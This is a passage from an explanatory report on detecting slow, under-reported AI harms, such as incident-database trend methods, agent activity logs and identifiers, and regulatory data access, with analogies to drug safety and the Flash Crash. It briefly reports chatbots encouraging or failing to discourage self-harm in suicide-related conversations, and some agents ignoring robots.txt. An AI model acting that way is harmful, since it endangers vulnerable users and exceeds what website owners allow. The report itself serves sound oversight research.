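| Unclassifiable | Either trend is flat or unknown | Either trend is flat or unknown |

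Because rough estimates could easily put a case in the wrong category, the analyst gives each one an uncertainty factor, u. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. The computer then draws possible values with this formula:

X = best estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u) / 1.96

Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. X then has a *log-normal* distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities that cannot be negative and whose estimates might be off by a multiple. If a database has recorded a minimum number of harms, the program discards any draw below that minimum.

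Each round produces one possible value for harm and one for exposure in each period, and the program classifies the result. Changes of less than about 5% count as flat. After many rounds, the analyst has a weight for each category instead of a single verdict. The method has no formula for choosing u, so the weights depend on the analyst's judgement of how wrong the estimates could be.

### Chatbots and self-harm

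Mengesha and colleagues tried the framework on conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025.

They first had a language model search the AI Incident Database and estimate how many cases each matching entry represented. For 2024 it found two entries, each about one suicide, so the count was 2. For 2025 it found 12 entries, which together represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

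Of those 12 entries, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were *composite reports*, which describe a whole pattern in one entry. Two of the composite reports accounted for nearly all of the increase. One covered OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered chatbot characters that appeared to promote harms such as suicide. The count could therefore have jumped because someone published an estimate in the second year, even if chatbots had behaved identically in both. The search tool's rule is to abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two.

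The OECD's monitor had the same problem on a smaller scale. It returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and composite reports, the researchers counted one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. The monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same death can appear as a new incident.

The researchers based their main estimate on published figures from companies and survey firms. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers combined this figure with ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the share of its users in the United States to estimate about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

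OpenAI had also tested how often its models gave undesired replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these results, the researchers estimated that 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They applied these rates to all chatbots and estimated that about 2.4 million conversations had undesired replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

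Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level, which makes the category Mitigating.

Mengesha and colleagues used uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The program subtracts the smaller share from the larger before it assigns weights, so disagreement between draws increases the Unclassifiable weight. The final weights were 58.6% Mitigating, 9.8% Escalating and 31.6% Unclassifiable.

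The main source of doubt, which those weights don't capture, is the share of undesired replies. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by this share, so an error in the number of users mostly cancels out when they divide harm by exposure. The share fell from 60% in 2024 to an average of about 33% in 2025. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation thus depends on assuming that OpenAI's test results for its own models hold for every competitor. Apps with chatbot characters, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, may not have improved in the same way.

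Annual totals also hide changes within the year. On the same assumptions, the monthly number of bad conversations rose until July 2025, fell by more than half in August and was well below its January level by December. The framework compares only the two yearly totals, so this counts as an increase in total harm.

"Mitigating" is also easy to misread, because here it describes a year with 1.6 million more bad conversations than the year before. The estimate counts bad conversations rather than injuries, and it leaves out people whom a chatbot talked out of hurting themselves. Anyone using the category to decide whether chatbots do more harm than good would need to know both the number of injuries and the number of people helped in this way.

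### Where the method works better, and where it fails

The framework has better data for self-driving cars, because US rules require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Incidents almost doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The framework gave Mitigating a weight of 91%.

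Even here, the denominator was partly guesswork. The industry association's mileage figures stopped in May 2025, so the researchers extended them using totals announced by the robotaxi company Waymo. To scale up from Waymo to the whole industry, they averaged two estimates of Waymo's market share, 49% and 68%.

Deliberate harms were much harder to classify. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only its 2025 report counted those that mentioned AI, about 4,400. Older research suggests that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer organisation. Nobody counts the deepfake scams that people ignore, so exposure is unknown too. The researchers thought exposure was probably growing faster than harm, but they recorded the case as Unclassifiable.

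### Six phases borrowed from public health

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, follow a harm over many months instead of comparing two periods. Health agencies often have to act during an epidemic before they have reliable case numbers, so they describe it in phases such as acceleration and decline. The paper proposes six phases for a type of AI incident:

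1. *No evidenced occurrence.* Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody could detect one.
2. *Rare occurrence.* Incidents are sporadic and the rate is very low.
3. *Rapid expansion, unmitigated.* Incidents grow faster than deployment, and effective controls are not yet in place.
4. *Endemic, unmitigated.* The rate has settled at a high level.
5. *Endemic, mitigated.* Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
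6. *Rare, mitigated.* Incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls are working.

A harm can also move backwards, for example if a safeguard stops working. Abraham and colleagues pair each phase with possible policy measures.

Before assigning a phase, they make three corrections to the monthly counts. The first, called *nowcasting*, adjusts for reporting delay, because counts for recent months are too low until the late reports arrive. If only a quarter of a month's incidents usually reach the database within four weeks, five reports in that time suggest a true total of about 20.

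Next they adjust for exposure. For self-driving cars, they measure exposure by miles driven in California. No such figure exists for deepfakes, so they count the stars given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months.

The last correction, for media attention, uses the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how many extra incidents publicity might have brought to light. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the result was not statistically significant. The direction of causation is also uncertain. A real increase in deepfakes would make more people search for the word, and the correction would then remove some of the harm it is supposed to reveal.

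### A test against mandatory records

Abraham and colleagues used collision reports for self-driving cars to check the results. Companies that test these cars in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. The researchers assigned phases once using only the AI Incident Database and once using the state's records, then compared the two.

The incident database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 media reports. Incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, and 57% of months had no recorded incidents. In the years that both sources covered, the database never listed more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

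The two sources put a month in the same phase only 15.3% of the time. Chance alone would have produced a match 9.7% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant correlation either.

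Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state records fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. But the average risk score in the incident database rose slightly over the next six months because of the press coverage. A regulator who relied on the database could have concluded that the suspension had made things worse.

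Some of the disagreement comes from the comparison itself. The database includes incidents outside California, and a few of its entries, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software, are not collisions. In over half of the months compared, the database had no incident while California had at least one collision, so the two could not have matched. The test is still strong evidence against reading phases directly from media reports, because self-driving crashes are sudden, visible and newsworthy, and media reports would presumably track gradual harms less well.

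Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the same reports. The team read the database entries, excluded Tesla's human-supervised cars and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They say this identified two of the most important shifts in the state records, but the match is approximate, because the nearest breaks their algorithm found in those records were in December 2021 and August 2023. They also already knew the industry's history and had the state data. A fairer test would use experts who had seen neither.

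### The deepfake changepoint

For deepfakes, there were no official records to check against. Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm to look for *changepoints*, dates when the average level of a series shifts, in data on 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The algorithm adds a changepoint only if doing so improves the fit by more than a set penalty, so a lower penalty produces more changepoints.

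The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. In the corrected data, the main changepoint came earlier, in March 2022. Over the next 43 months, the level averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the full-period mean. The paper interprets this as a lasting move from a dormant state to an endemic one, which appeared in the raw counts only later.

Deepfake incidents almost certainly became more common, but the date of the increase is less certain. The researchers repeated the analysis, varying how quickly GitHub stars lose weight. Halving the weight every 6 or 12 months put the main break in February 2022, while the standard 24 months put it in September 2021 instead of March 2022. With a lower penalty, the level first rose above the overall mean in January 2023. The researchers connect the March 2022 break to the release of popular face-swapping tools, but the date varies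 by up to 16 months across these analyses, so it is weak evidence about any particular release.

Choosing the label also required judgement. Under the six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 qualified as "endemic, mitigated". The researchers called it "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that an outside measure had reduced the risk. Their caution is reasonable, but two teams with the same data could tell a government opposite things about whether controls were working.

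The choice of denominator matters just as much. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any segment that the lower-penalty analysis identified. Yet the corrected risk was close to average because deepfake tools had gained so many GitHub stars. Stars measure interest among GitHub users, which may have little to do with how many deepfakes people make or see.

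### How drug-safety agencies find signals

Medicines regulators have a related problem, since a database of suspected side effects does not show how many people took each drug without trouble. One solution is *disproportionality analysis*, which compares reports with other reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that this method identifies combinations of a drug and an event that are reported more often than the rest of the database would predict.

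Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 198,000 |

Liver injury makes up 1% of the reports for other drugs. If drug A were typical, its 1,000 reports would include about 10 of liver injury, but they include 40. The *reporting odds ratio* expresses the difference:

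ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (40 / 960) / (2,000 / 198,000) ≈ 4.1

A ratio of 1 would mean that liver injury makes up the same share of reports for drug A as for other drugs. The 95% confidence interval here runs from about 3.0 to 5.7. With 4 reports of liver injury and 96 others, the ratio would be the same but the interval would widen to about 1.5 to 11. Agencies therefore look at the uncertainty as well as the ratio.

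This works without a denominator because exposure cancels out. Sales of drug A change its liver reports and its other reports by the same factor, so dividing a by b removes their effect. The same division corrects for doctors being twice as likely to report any problem with drug A because it is new. If doctors are twice as likely to report liver injury with any drug, dividing by the ratio for the other drugs removes that effect. Reporting habits distort the result only when they change for a specific pair of drug and injury, as they might after a news story about drug A and liver damage.

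Such a news story is one reason why a high ratio is only a *signal*, a reason to investigate. There are several others:

- Doctors may prescribe drug A mainly to people who already have liver disease.
- Several people may have reported the same case.
- Drug A may cause few other problems, which makes b small and the ratio high even if liver injury is no more common than with other drugs.
- An agency that checks thousands of combinations will find some high ratios by chance.

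A ratio of 4 also does not mean drug A quadruples the risk of liver injury. According to FDAnews' *EU Offers Step-by-Step Guidance on New Pharmacovigilance Regs*, a draft European guideline accepted that disproportionate reporting may need no further investigation.

Setting the threshold for an alert involves a trade-off, because changing it affects both how many real problems the screening finds and how many false alarms it produces (*Choosing thresholds for statistical signal detection with the proportional reporting ratio*). The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* advises agencies to define their criteria objectively where possible, which makes it harder to dismiss an inconvenient signal afterwards.

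Some evidence suggests that screening helps. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* describes a study in which the European Medicines Agency applied a statistical method to its database of past reports. In about 54% of the cases with a report of a clinically important reaction, the method could have detected safety problems earlier than routine monitoring. The agency recommended using the two together.

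A similar screen for AI could compare complaints about one companion app with complaints about all the others. If 8% of the app's complaints mentioned losing touch with friends, compared with 2% for the other apps, an agency would have a reason to look closer, even if the company kept its user numbers secret. The screen would need a large database with consistent categories for both products and harms. The AI Incident Database had about 1,460 incidents of every kind when Mengesha and colleagues described it, so most combinations of product and harm would have very few.

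The comparison would also miss any harm that all the products share. If every companion app made its users equally dependent, each app would have a ratio near 1, however severe the dependence became. This limitation is serious when comparing AI products because many of them run on the same few models.

### What no correction can recover

None of these methods can supply exposure data that nobody has collected or that companies keep private. Estimates from web traffic or GitHub stars may be good enough to show that use has tripled, but they are much less useful for detecting a 10% change in harm per use. Disproportionality analysis does not need exposure data, but it cannot produce a rate.

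The methods also cannot count a harm that nobody recognises. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a case must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, connect it to AI, create a record and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the cases that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 2% would pass all six.

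When only a small share of cases is reported, an analyst can estimate the total by scaling up the number of reports, but this doesn't work if there are none. There may be no reports when drivers pay slightly too much for petrol because of pricing software, or when a user slowly loses confidence in his own judgement, and a count of zero is compatible with any amount of harm. For harms that are too diffuse or private for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

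## What records of agent activity exist and who can see them

Companies that run AI agents can record nearly everything the agents do, and these records can reveal harm that nobody has reported. But when harm builds up across a network of agents, the records are scattered among several companies, and outsiders may have no right to see any of them.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request in plain English to a booking agent, but the message leaves out the departure airport and the class of seat. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

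The contractor would soon complain about that ticket. Now suppose that the agent makes a milder mistake every day, choosing slightly dearer fares than necessary for staff who don't notice, and that the travel budget is 6% overspent by the end of the year. To explain the overspend, an investigator has to find out four things about each booking:

- Which agent chose the fare? The fault may lie in one agent or in every copy of it.
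- For whom did it act? The answer identifies both the person affected and the person who should have been supervising.
- What information did it have? Without this, nobody can separate the chatbot's omission from the booking agent's assumption.
- In what order did things happen? If two airlines' prices rise on the same afternoon, only accurate times can show which one moved first.

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigation of this kind can fail. The record may have gaps. It may be complete but so long that the decisive step is hard to find. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems. In the third case they can still document the pattern, but the harm can only be accurately attributed to the whole group, which makes liability harder to assign.

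### Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) set out the original proposal for collecting information about agent activity. The proposal includes the *agent identifier*, a label on an agent's output that shows an agent was involved and, in more specific versions, which one. The label can be a line of text in the header of a request to another company's software, or a watermark on an image.

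The *deployer*, the company that runs the agent and offers it to users, is best placed to add the label because all of the agent's output passes through the deployer's systems. Someone then has to decide which outputs need a label, who can read the label and how much it reveals. A restaurant may only need to know that software made a booking, while a bank may need to know which agent ordered a payment and on whose authority.

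An identifier can also point to an *agent card*, a file that might list the underlying model and its test results, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the names of its user, developer and deployer. If several people complain about a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to investigate.

For harm that surfaces slowly, the labels may be more useful for counting actions than for tracing individual ones. Restaurants that could tell agent bookings from human ones could compare cancellation rates between the two. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could use summary statistics based on identifiers to learn how much agents are used in high-risk settings, which would supply some of the missing exposure data.

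Identifiers fail when nobody has to attach them, as when a person downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent at home, with no deployer to add one. Agents can also start other agents, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when one had done so. An agent that logs in with an employee's password will look like that employee in the company's records. Technical standards for agent credentials have advanced since 2024, but compliance is uneven. Some popular agents still ignore robots.txt, the long-established file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone.

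The main objection to identifiers is that they expose users. An agent that books its owner's medical appointments, pays the bills and writes to a lawyer leaves records that describe the owner's life. Chan and colleagues accept that information about agents may amount to information about their users, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through one company. But an identifier doesn't have to include the user's name. The deployer could keep the record of which identifier belongs to whom, and disclose it only when an investigator shows a compelling need or an independent third party approves the request. This protects users from other businesses and from officials who are merely curious, but the deployer can still see what each agent does and whose it is.

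### Activity logs

*Activity logs* record what goes into an agent and what comes out. They can include messages, calls to outside tools, changes to the agent's memory and the reasoning it writes out before acting.

Records of agent activity are usually held by the company that deploys the agent and by the providers of the tools and services it uses. The deployer can see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, although it may choose not to store them. A service provider sees only the requests it receives, but it receives them from every agent that uses the service. In the Sydney example, the airline's log would show the ticket purchase but not the misunderstanding that led to it. A service provider's records can sometimes be the better source. On DseWiki, for example, researchers worked from the wiki's page history without access to OpenAI's logs.

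Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations log both each message and what the receiving agent inferred from it. A log of messages alone would show that the contractor's request had no departure airport, but it would omit the booking agent's inference that it was dealing with an executive, which would explain the business-class fare. Investigators should treat these logged inferences with some caution, since the reasoning a language model writes down does not always match how it reached its answer.

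The log also has to go back far enough to show where an error began. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. An investigator who had only the last agent's records would often miss the source of the failure.

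Investigating slow harms requires logs that are kept for a long time. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's effects may appear after it has stopped running, and that its user may have started another agent to continue the same work. Someone would then have to keep both agents' logs and link them. Commercial providers have often kept logs only briefly or not at all. When Chan and colleagues wrote, cloud companies were offering some business customers language models without logging, and Google's version kept records for only 72 hours.

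Once the postponed duties take effect, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate many accidents. But if an employer notices after two years that its hiring agent has been marking down one group, and the logs were kept only for the minimum period, the first 18 months of evidence will be gone.

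Keeping records longer increases the risk of leaks and abuse, and European data-protection law restricts how long companies can keep personal data. Chan and colleagues propose giving people different levels of access. Some would see only totals, others would see individual records with the names removed, and a few could request identifiable records for a stated purpose. A company could also delete the detailed records early and keep the totals. That saves money and protects users, but people could then use the totals to answer only the questions that someone thought of before the deletion.

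Extensive logs may still be useless if nobody can follow them. Reid and colleagues suggest testing this by asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a sample of completed tasks, then measuring how accurate they are and how long they need. An organisation can do this before anything goes wrong to learn whether it has recorded the right things.

### Monitoring the wider population of agents

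Some patterns appear only in combined records from many agents or companies. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens CVs, conducts interviews, makes hiring decisions and then assesses the people it hired. Any bias might become entrenched within one company but be fully apparent only in records from many.

A hiring agent's bias can be too small to detect in one employer's records but detectable in the combined records of many. Suppose the agent cuts one group's chance of getting a job from 10% to 9%. An employer with 200 applicants from that group would hire about 18 of them instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 500 such employers, there would be about 9,000 hires instead of 10,000, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A deployer that sold the agent to all 500 might be able to see this pattern, but perhaps nobody could if the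 sales were split among ten deployers.

*Ecosystem monitoring* tries to observe agents at this level. Some of it can happen in real time. Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use identifiers to group agents that interact, then raise an alert when, for example, their prices move together. Such a system need not store anything, which appeals to customers worried about confidentiality. But it can catch only problems that are recognisable at the time, so finding a bias that takes two years to appear requires stored data.

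Several kinds of company could contribute records. Cloud providers can notice very large deployments because they use a lot of computing power, but can't tell from this what the agents are doing. Banks, shops and other services can count the agents that contact them. Public software libraries record which tools people download for their agents. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of such tools, and that half of the downloaded ones were designed for unconstrained environments. Most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Download figures show what agents are equipped to do, but not how often they do it or with what result.

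In 2026, most monitoring of running agents still happens inside individual companies' systems. Shared formats for exchanging the data are at an early stage, and an agent running on someone's own laptop may appear only in the records of the services it visits.

Closing these gaps could concentrate power. A handful of companies provide most cloud computing, so Chan and colleagues think monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Services could instead accept only agents from approved deployers, but that would push users toward those deployers, even if the deployers' agents worked badly in the user's language or collected too much data. Chan and colleagues consider limiting the requirement to high-risk services or business use. They also suggest a free, independent certifier like the non-profit Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates websites need for secure connections.

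A limit of this kind is probably right for general identification, but it would leave personal use, where people might come to depend on a companion or an assistant, largely unobserved. Chan and colleagues do not recommend that governments introduce any of these measures immediately, and they call for more work on the side effects.

### Fewer records as control is divided

How much an investigator can reconstruct depends heavily on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance shared between any two interacting agents. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls all the agents. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, as in an online marketplace. An *open environment* has no central authority, and any shared rules depend on voluntary adoption.

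| Question | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The organisation can give every agent its own identity | Participants can tell if they all use one identity system | Many agents have no identity that others can verify |
| For whom? | The organisation can tie each task to a named person | Each participant knows whom its own agents serve; others depend on the shared rules | Often nobody else can find out |
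| On what input? | The organisation can log every message | Each participant logs its own side | An organisation has only its own side |
| In what order? | One log can cover the whole sequence | Someone has to join several logs | Parts of the sequence may be missing for good |

In the Sydney example, both agents belong to the contractor's company, so the company could have a full record, but it would have to create one. Reid and colleagues warn of agents that share an account and agents that serve many people without recording who requested each task. In both cases, an investigator could identify the responsible agent but not the person accountable for it. The technology to prevent this already exists, so a company that cannot identify that person has usually neglected to set it up.

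Suppose instead that the booking agent belongs to a travel marketplace. The company's log now ends with the request, where the marketplace's log begins. Explaining the overspend requires both logs. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and a common log in which any later alteration can be detected. Each participant would sign the records of its own agents with a cryptographic key. The signature would stop the participant from later disowning its account, but would not prove that the account is accurate.

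Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to sharing logs between companies than to keeping them within one. An airline's log could reveal how it sets fares, and rivals that could read one another's pricing records might keep prices high more easily. A shared log therefore needs a custodian, such as the marketplace operator or a regulator, that can combine the records without showing them to competitors. This role gives the custodian considerable power, so a marketplace that also sells its own products would be a poor choice.

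In an open environment, the contractor's personal assistant might negotiate with agents whose owners it cannot identify. No organisation has the standing to issue identities to all of these agents. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents but has little reason to issue them to anyone else's. An agent without a fixed identity can behave badly and then use another name in its next transaction. Voluntary standards help with agents whose owners adopt them, but those owners are likely to be the easiest to find anyway.

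A company may also be in a less controlled tier than it thinks. If customers send their own agents to a website built for people, the company's customer records will mix people and agents, and it cannot force the agents to identify themselves. A change in average behaviour might then reflect a change in the proportion of visitors that are agents. That could ruin the comparison with earlier years that is often needed to detect a slow harm.

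For now, the situation is better than the third tier suggests. In consultations with a selection of companies up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that businesses rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Agents working for different employees mostly met by accident, through shared documents, calendars or code. In most cases, the agents that meet belong to the same organisation, which could still keep a complete record. Agreeing on formats would be much easier now than after thousands of companies have built incompatible systems.

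### How long it took to explain the Flash Crash

Financial markets had this problem earlier. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading contributed to the fall, which, according to Reid and colleagues, briefly removed about $1 trillion from the value of US shares. The two federal agencies that oversee these markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, took nearly five months to reconstruct the trading and published their joint staff report on 30 September.

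The quality of the records varied by market. The main stock-index futures contract traded on a single exchange, whose data linked each trade to an account, so investigators could describe in detail how one group of traders behaved. In one 14-second period, high-frequency trading firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly by passing the same ones among themselves, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

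Shares were harder to follow because they traded on many exchanges and private venues. No database covered every order from start to finish. Existing records came in different formats, were hard to link across venues and often did not identify the customer behind an order.

The cause of the crash remained in dispute even though there were good records. The joint report emphasised a large automated sale of futures by one institutional investor. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. He had placed large sell orders and cancelled them before they could be filled. The exchange had records of those orders all along, but economists still disagree about how much the orders contributed to the crash.

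The SEC proposed a *consolidated audit trail*, a single database of orders and trades in US shares and options, within weeks of the crash. It took much longer to build:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the audit trail |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts the rule that requires it |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves the detailed plan |
| 2019 | The exchanges replace the first contractor after delays |
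| June 2020 | Brokers begin to send in their records |
| 2024 | The system reaches full operation |

Disputes over cost and privacy partly caused the delay, and they would also affect any similar database for AI agents. The audit trail's annual budget grew to more than $200 million, well above early estimates. Critics objected to storing the personal details of millions of investors in one place, where a single breach could expose them all. In February 2025, the SEC dropped the requirement to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the database.

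A narrower system might have avoided some of this. Chan and colleagues mention that the futures regulator collects identifiable information about traders whose business exceeds a set threshold, so it can combine their accounts at different brokers. A similar threshold could work for large operators of AI agents, but it would miss harm from millions of small users, such as savers whose assistants all switch banks at once.

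Finance also started with advantages that agent networks lack. Exchanges and brokers were licensed and already had to keep records, and a trade has a price, a quantity and a time that everyone understands. Linking those records still took ten years to begin and 14 to complete, so a database of all agent activity is not a realistic short-term goal. A common record format for one sector, such as online travel or retail pricing, is more plausible.

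### Researchers' access to platform data in Europe

Authorities can obtain some existing records without building a new database. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. These services must assess their *systemic risks* at least once a year, including harm to minors, public health, elections, and people's physical and mental well-being.

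This duty doesn't depend on an incident occurring first, so it suits gradual harm better than most reporting rules do. Independent auditors check compliance, and the company has to publish a version of its assessment. But the company also carries out the assessment and chooses most of the measures, so the assessment can easily omit a harm that the company doesn't look for.

Since October 2025, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers apply for data that a platform does not make public, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator examines the application and, if it approves, sends the platform a formal request.

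The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Either way, it must propose an alternative. This is a sensible way to handle trade secrets, because a company cannot simply refuse, and a researcher studying whether a feed increases loneliness may not need the code that ranks the posts.

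A separate provision covers data that is public on the platform, such as posts anyone can view. In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to such data.

These powers leave large gaps for AI agents. The agents on Moltbook had roughly 17,000 human owners, far below the threshold of 45 million users. A companion app may also be too small, or may not count as a platform if its users only talk to the software and never share anything publicly. A social network full of AI accounts could hand over their posts, but would not have the instructions that owners gave to agents running elsewhere.

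### Orders from the US Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer detailed questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies that offer chatbots people may use as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The FTC asked how the companies test for and monitor negative effects, especially on children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how they make money from user engagement, how they design and approve characters, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

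Unlike incident reports, these orders can uncover internal research that outsiders would not know to request, and they let the FTC put the same questions to several companies at once and see where the companies measure different things. The orders also require no minimum number of users, unlike the strictest European rules.

The public may wait years for the findings. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video-streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The law restricts what the agency can reveal about trade secrets and confidential business information, so other researchers may see only a summary. Each set of answers also covers a company's practices for only a limited period, and detecting a slow harm may require repeating the same measurement every quarter.

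The European and American powers also depend on which records companies have kept. A platform can tell European regulators that it does not have the data, and the FTC cannot recover a conversation log that a company has deleted. If authorities want to study changes over several years, they need to specify before those changes begin which records companies must keep.

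## How to look for harm that nobody reports

*Active surveillance* means looking for harm through surveys, follow-up studies or routine data instead of waiting for reports. Medicines regulators use it to detect when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, which voluntary reports reveal poorly.

### How rofecoxib's heart risk emerged

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) from May 1999 to September 2004, and more than 80 million people took it. It increased their risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors had little reason to report these as side effects, because heart attacks are common among older people anyway. In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) think it very unlikely that a clinician in those years would have linked a patient's heart attack to the drug.

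An early hint came from VIGOR, a trial in which Merck compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks. No group took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that the trial's authors suggested naproxen was preventing them. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis that included unpublished VIGOR data and found a significant increase in serious cardiovascular events among rofecoxib users.

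Merck withdrew rofecoxib only in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. The same excess among all 80 million users would mean about 1.3 million extra cases, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. This estimate is rough because many people took the drug only when they were in pain.

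Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records to find out how much sooner the danger of rofecoxib could have been detected. They began with a *case–control* comparison among people who had taken the drug at some point, matching 3,218 patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar patients who had not. If the drug were harmless, both groups should have been equally likely to be taking it. But 42% of the patients who fell ill were current users, compared with 37.5% of the others. After adjustment for differences such as smoking and earlier heart disease, current users had an 18% higher risk than past users.

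They also ran a *case-crossover* study, which compares each patient with their own past, so lasting traits such as a family history of heart disease cannot explain the difference. About 42% of the patients were using rofecoxib in the three months before they fell ill, but only 29% in earlier three-month periods. This gave an 83% higher risk of falling ill while using the drug.

The researchers then repeated both analyses as if they had only the first year of data, the first two years, and so on. The case-crossover result became statistically significant with two years of data and the case–control result with three. The two-year figure is probably optimistic. Use of a new drug usually rises, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues note that rising use inflates case-crossover estimates because patients are then more likely to be taking the drug later than earlier. The researchers also knew which drug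 and illnesses to examine.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) partly answered the objection about hindsight in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* They searched seven European health databases with a method that requires no prior suspicion. According to Moslemzadeh and colleagues, the method detected the heart-attack signal four years earlier than voluntary reports did.

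Brownstein and colleagues used much cruder data, the monthly rate of heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals. Their method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far each month is above the expected level, so that small excesses add up until they cross an alarm line. They set the line to allow one false alarm every 50 months. The total first crossed it in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. That crossing alone was weak evidence, because such a line would produce a false alarm within 13 months nearly a quarter of the time. But the total crossed again in November 2000 and stayed above the line for 48 months, until just after Merck withdrew the drug.

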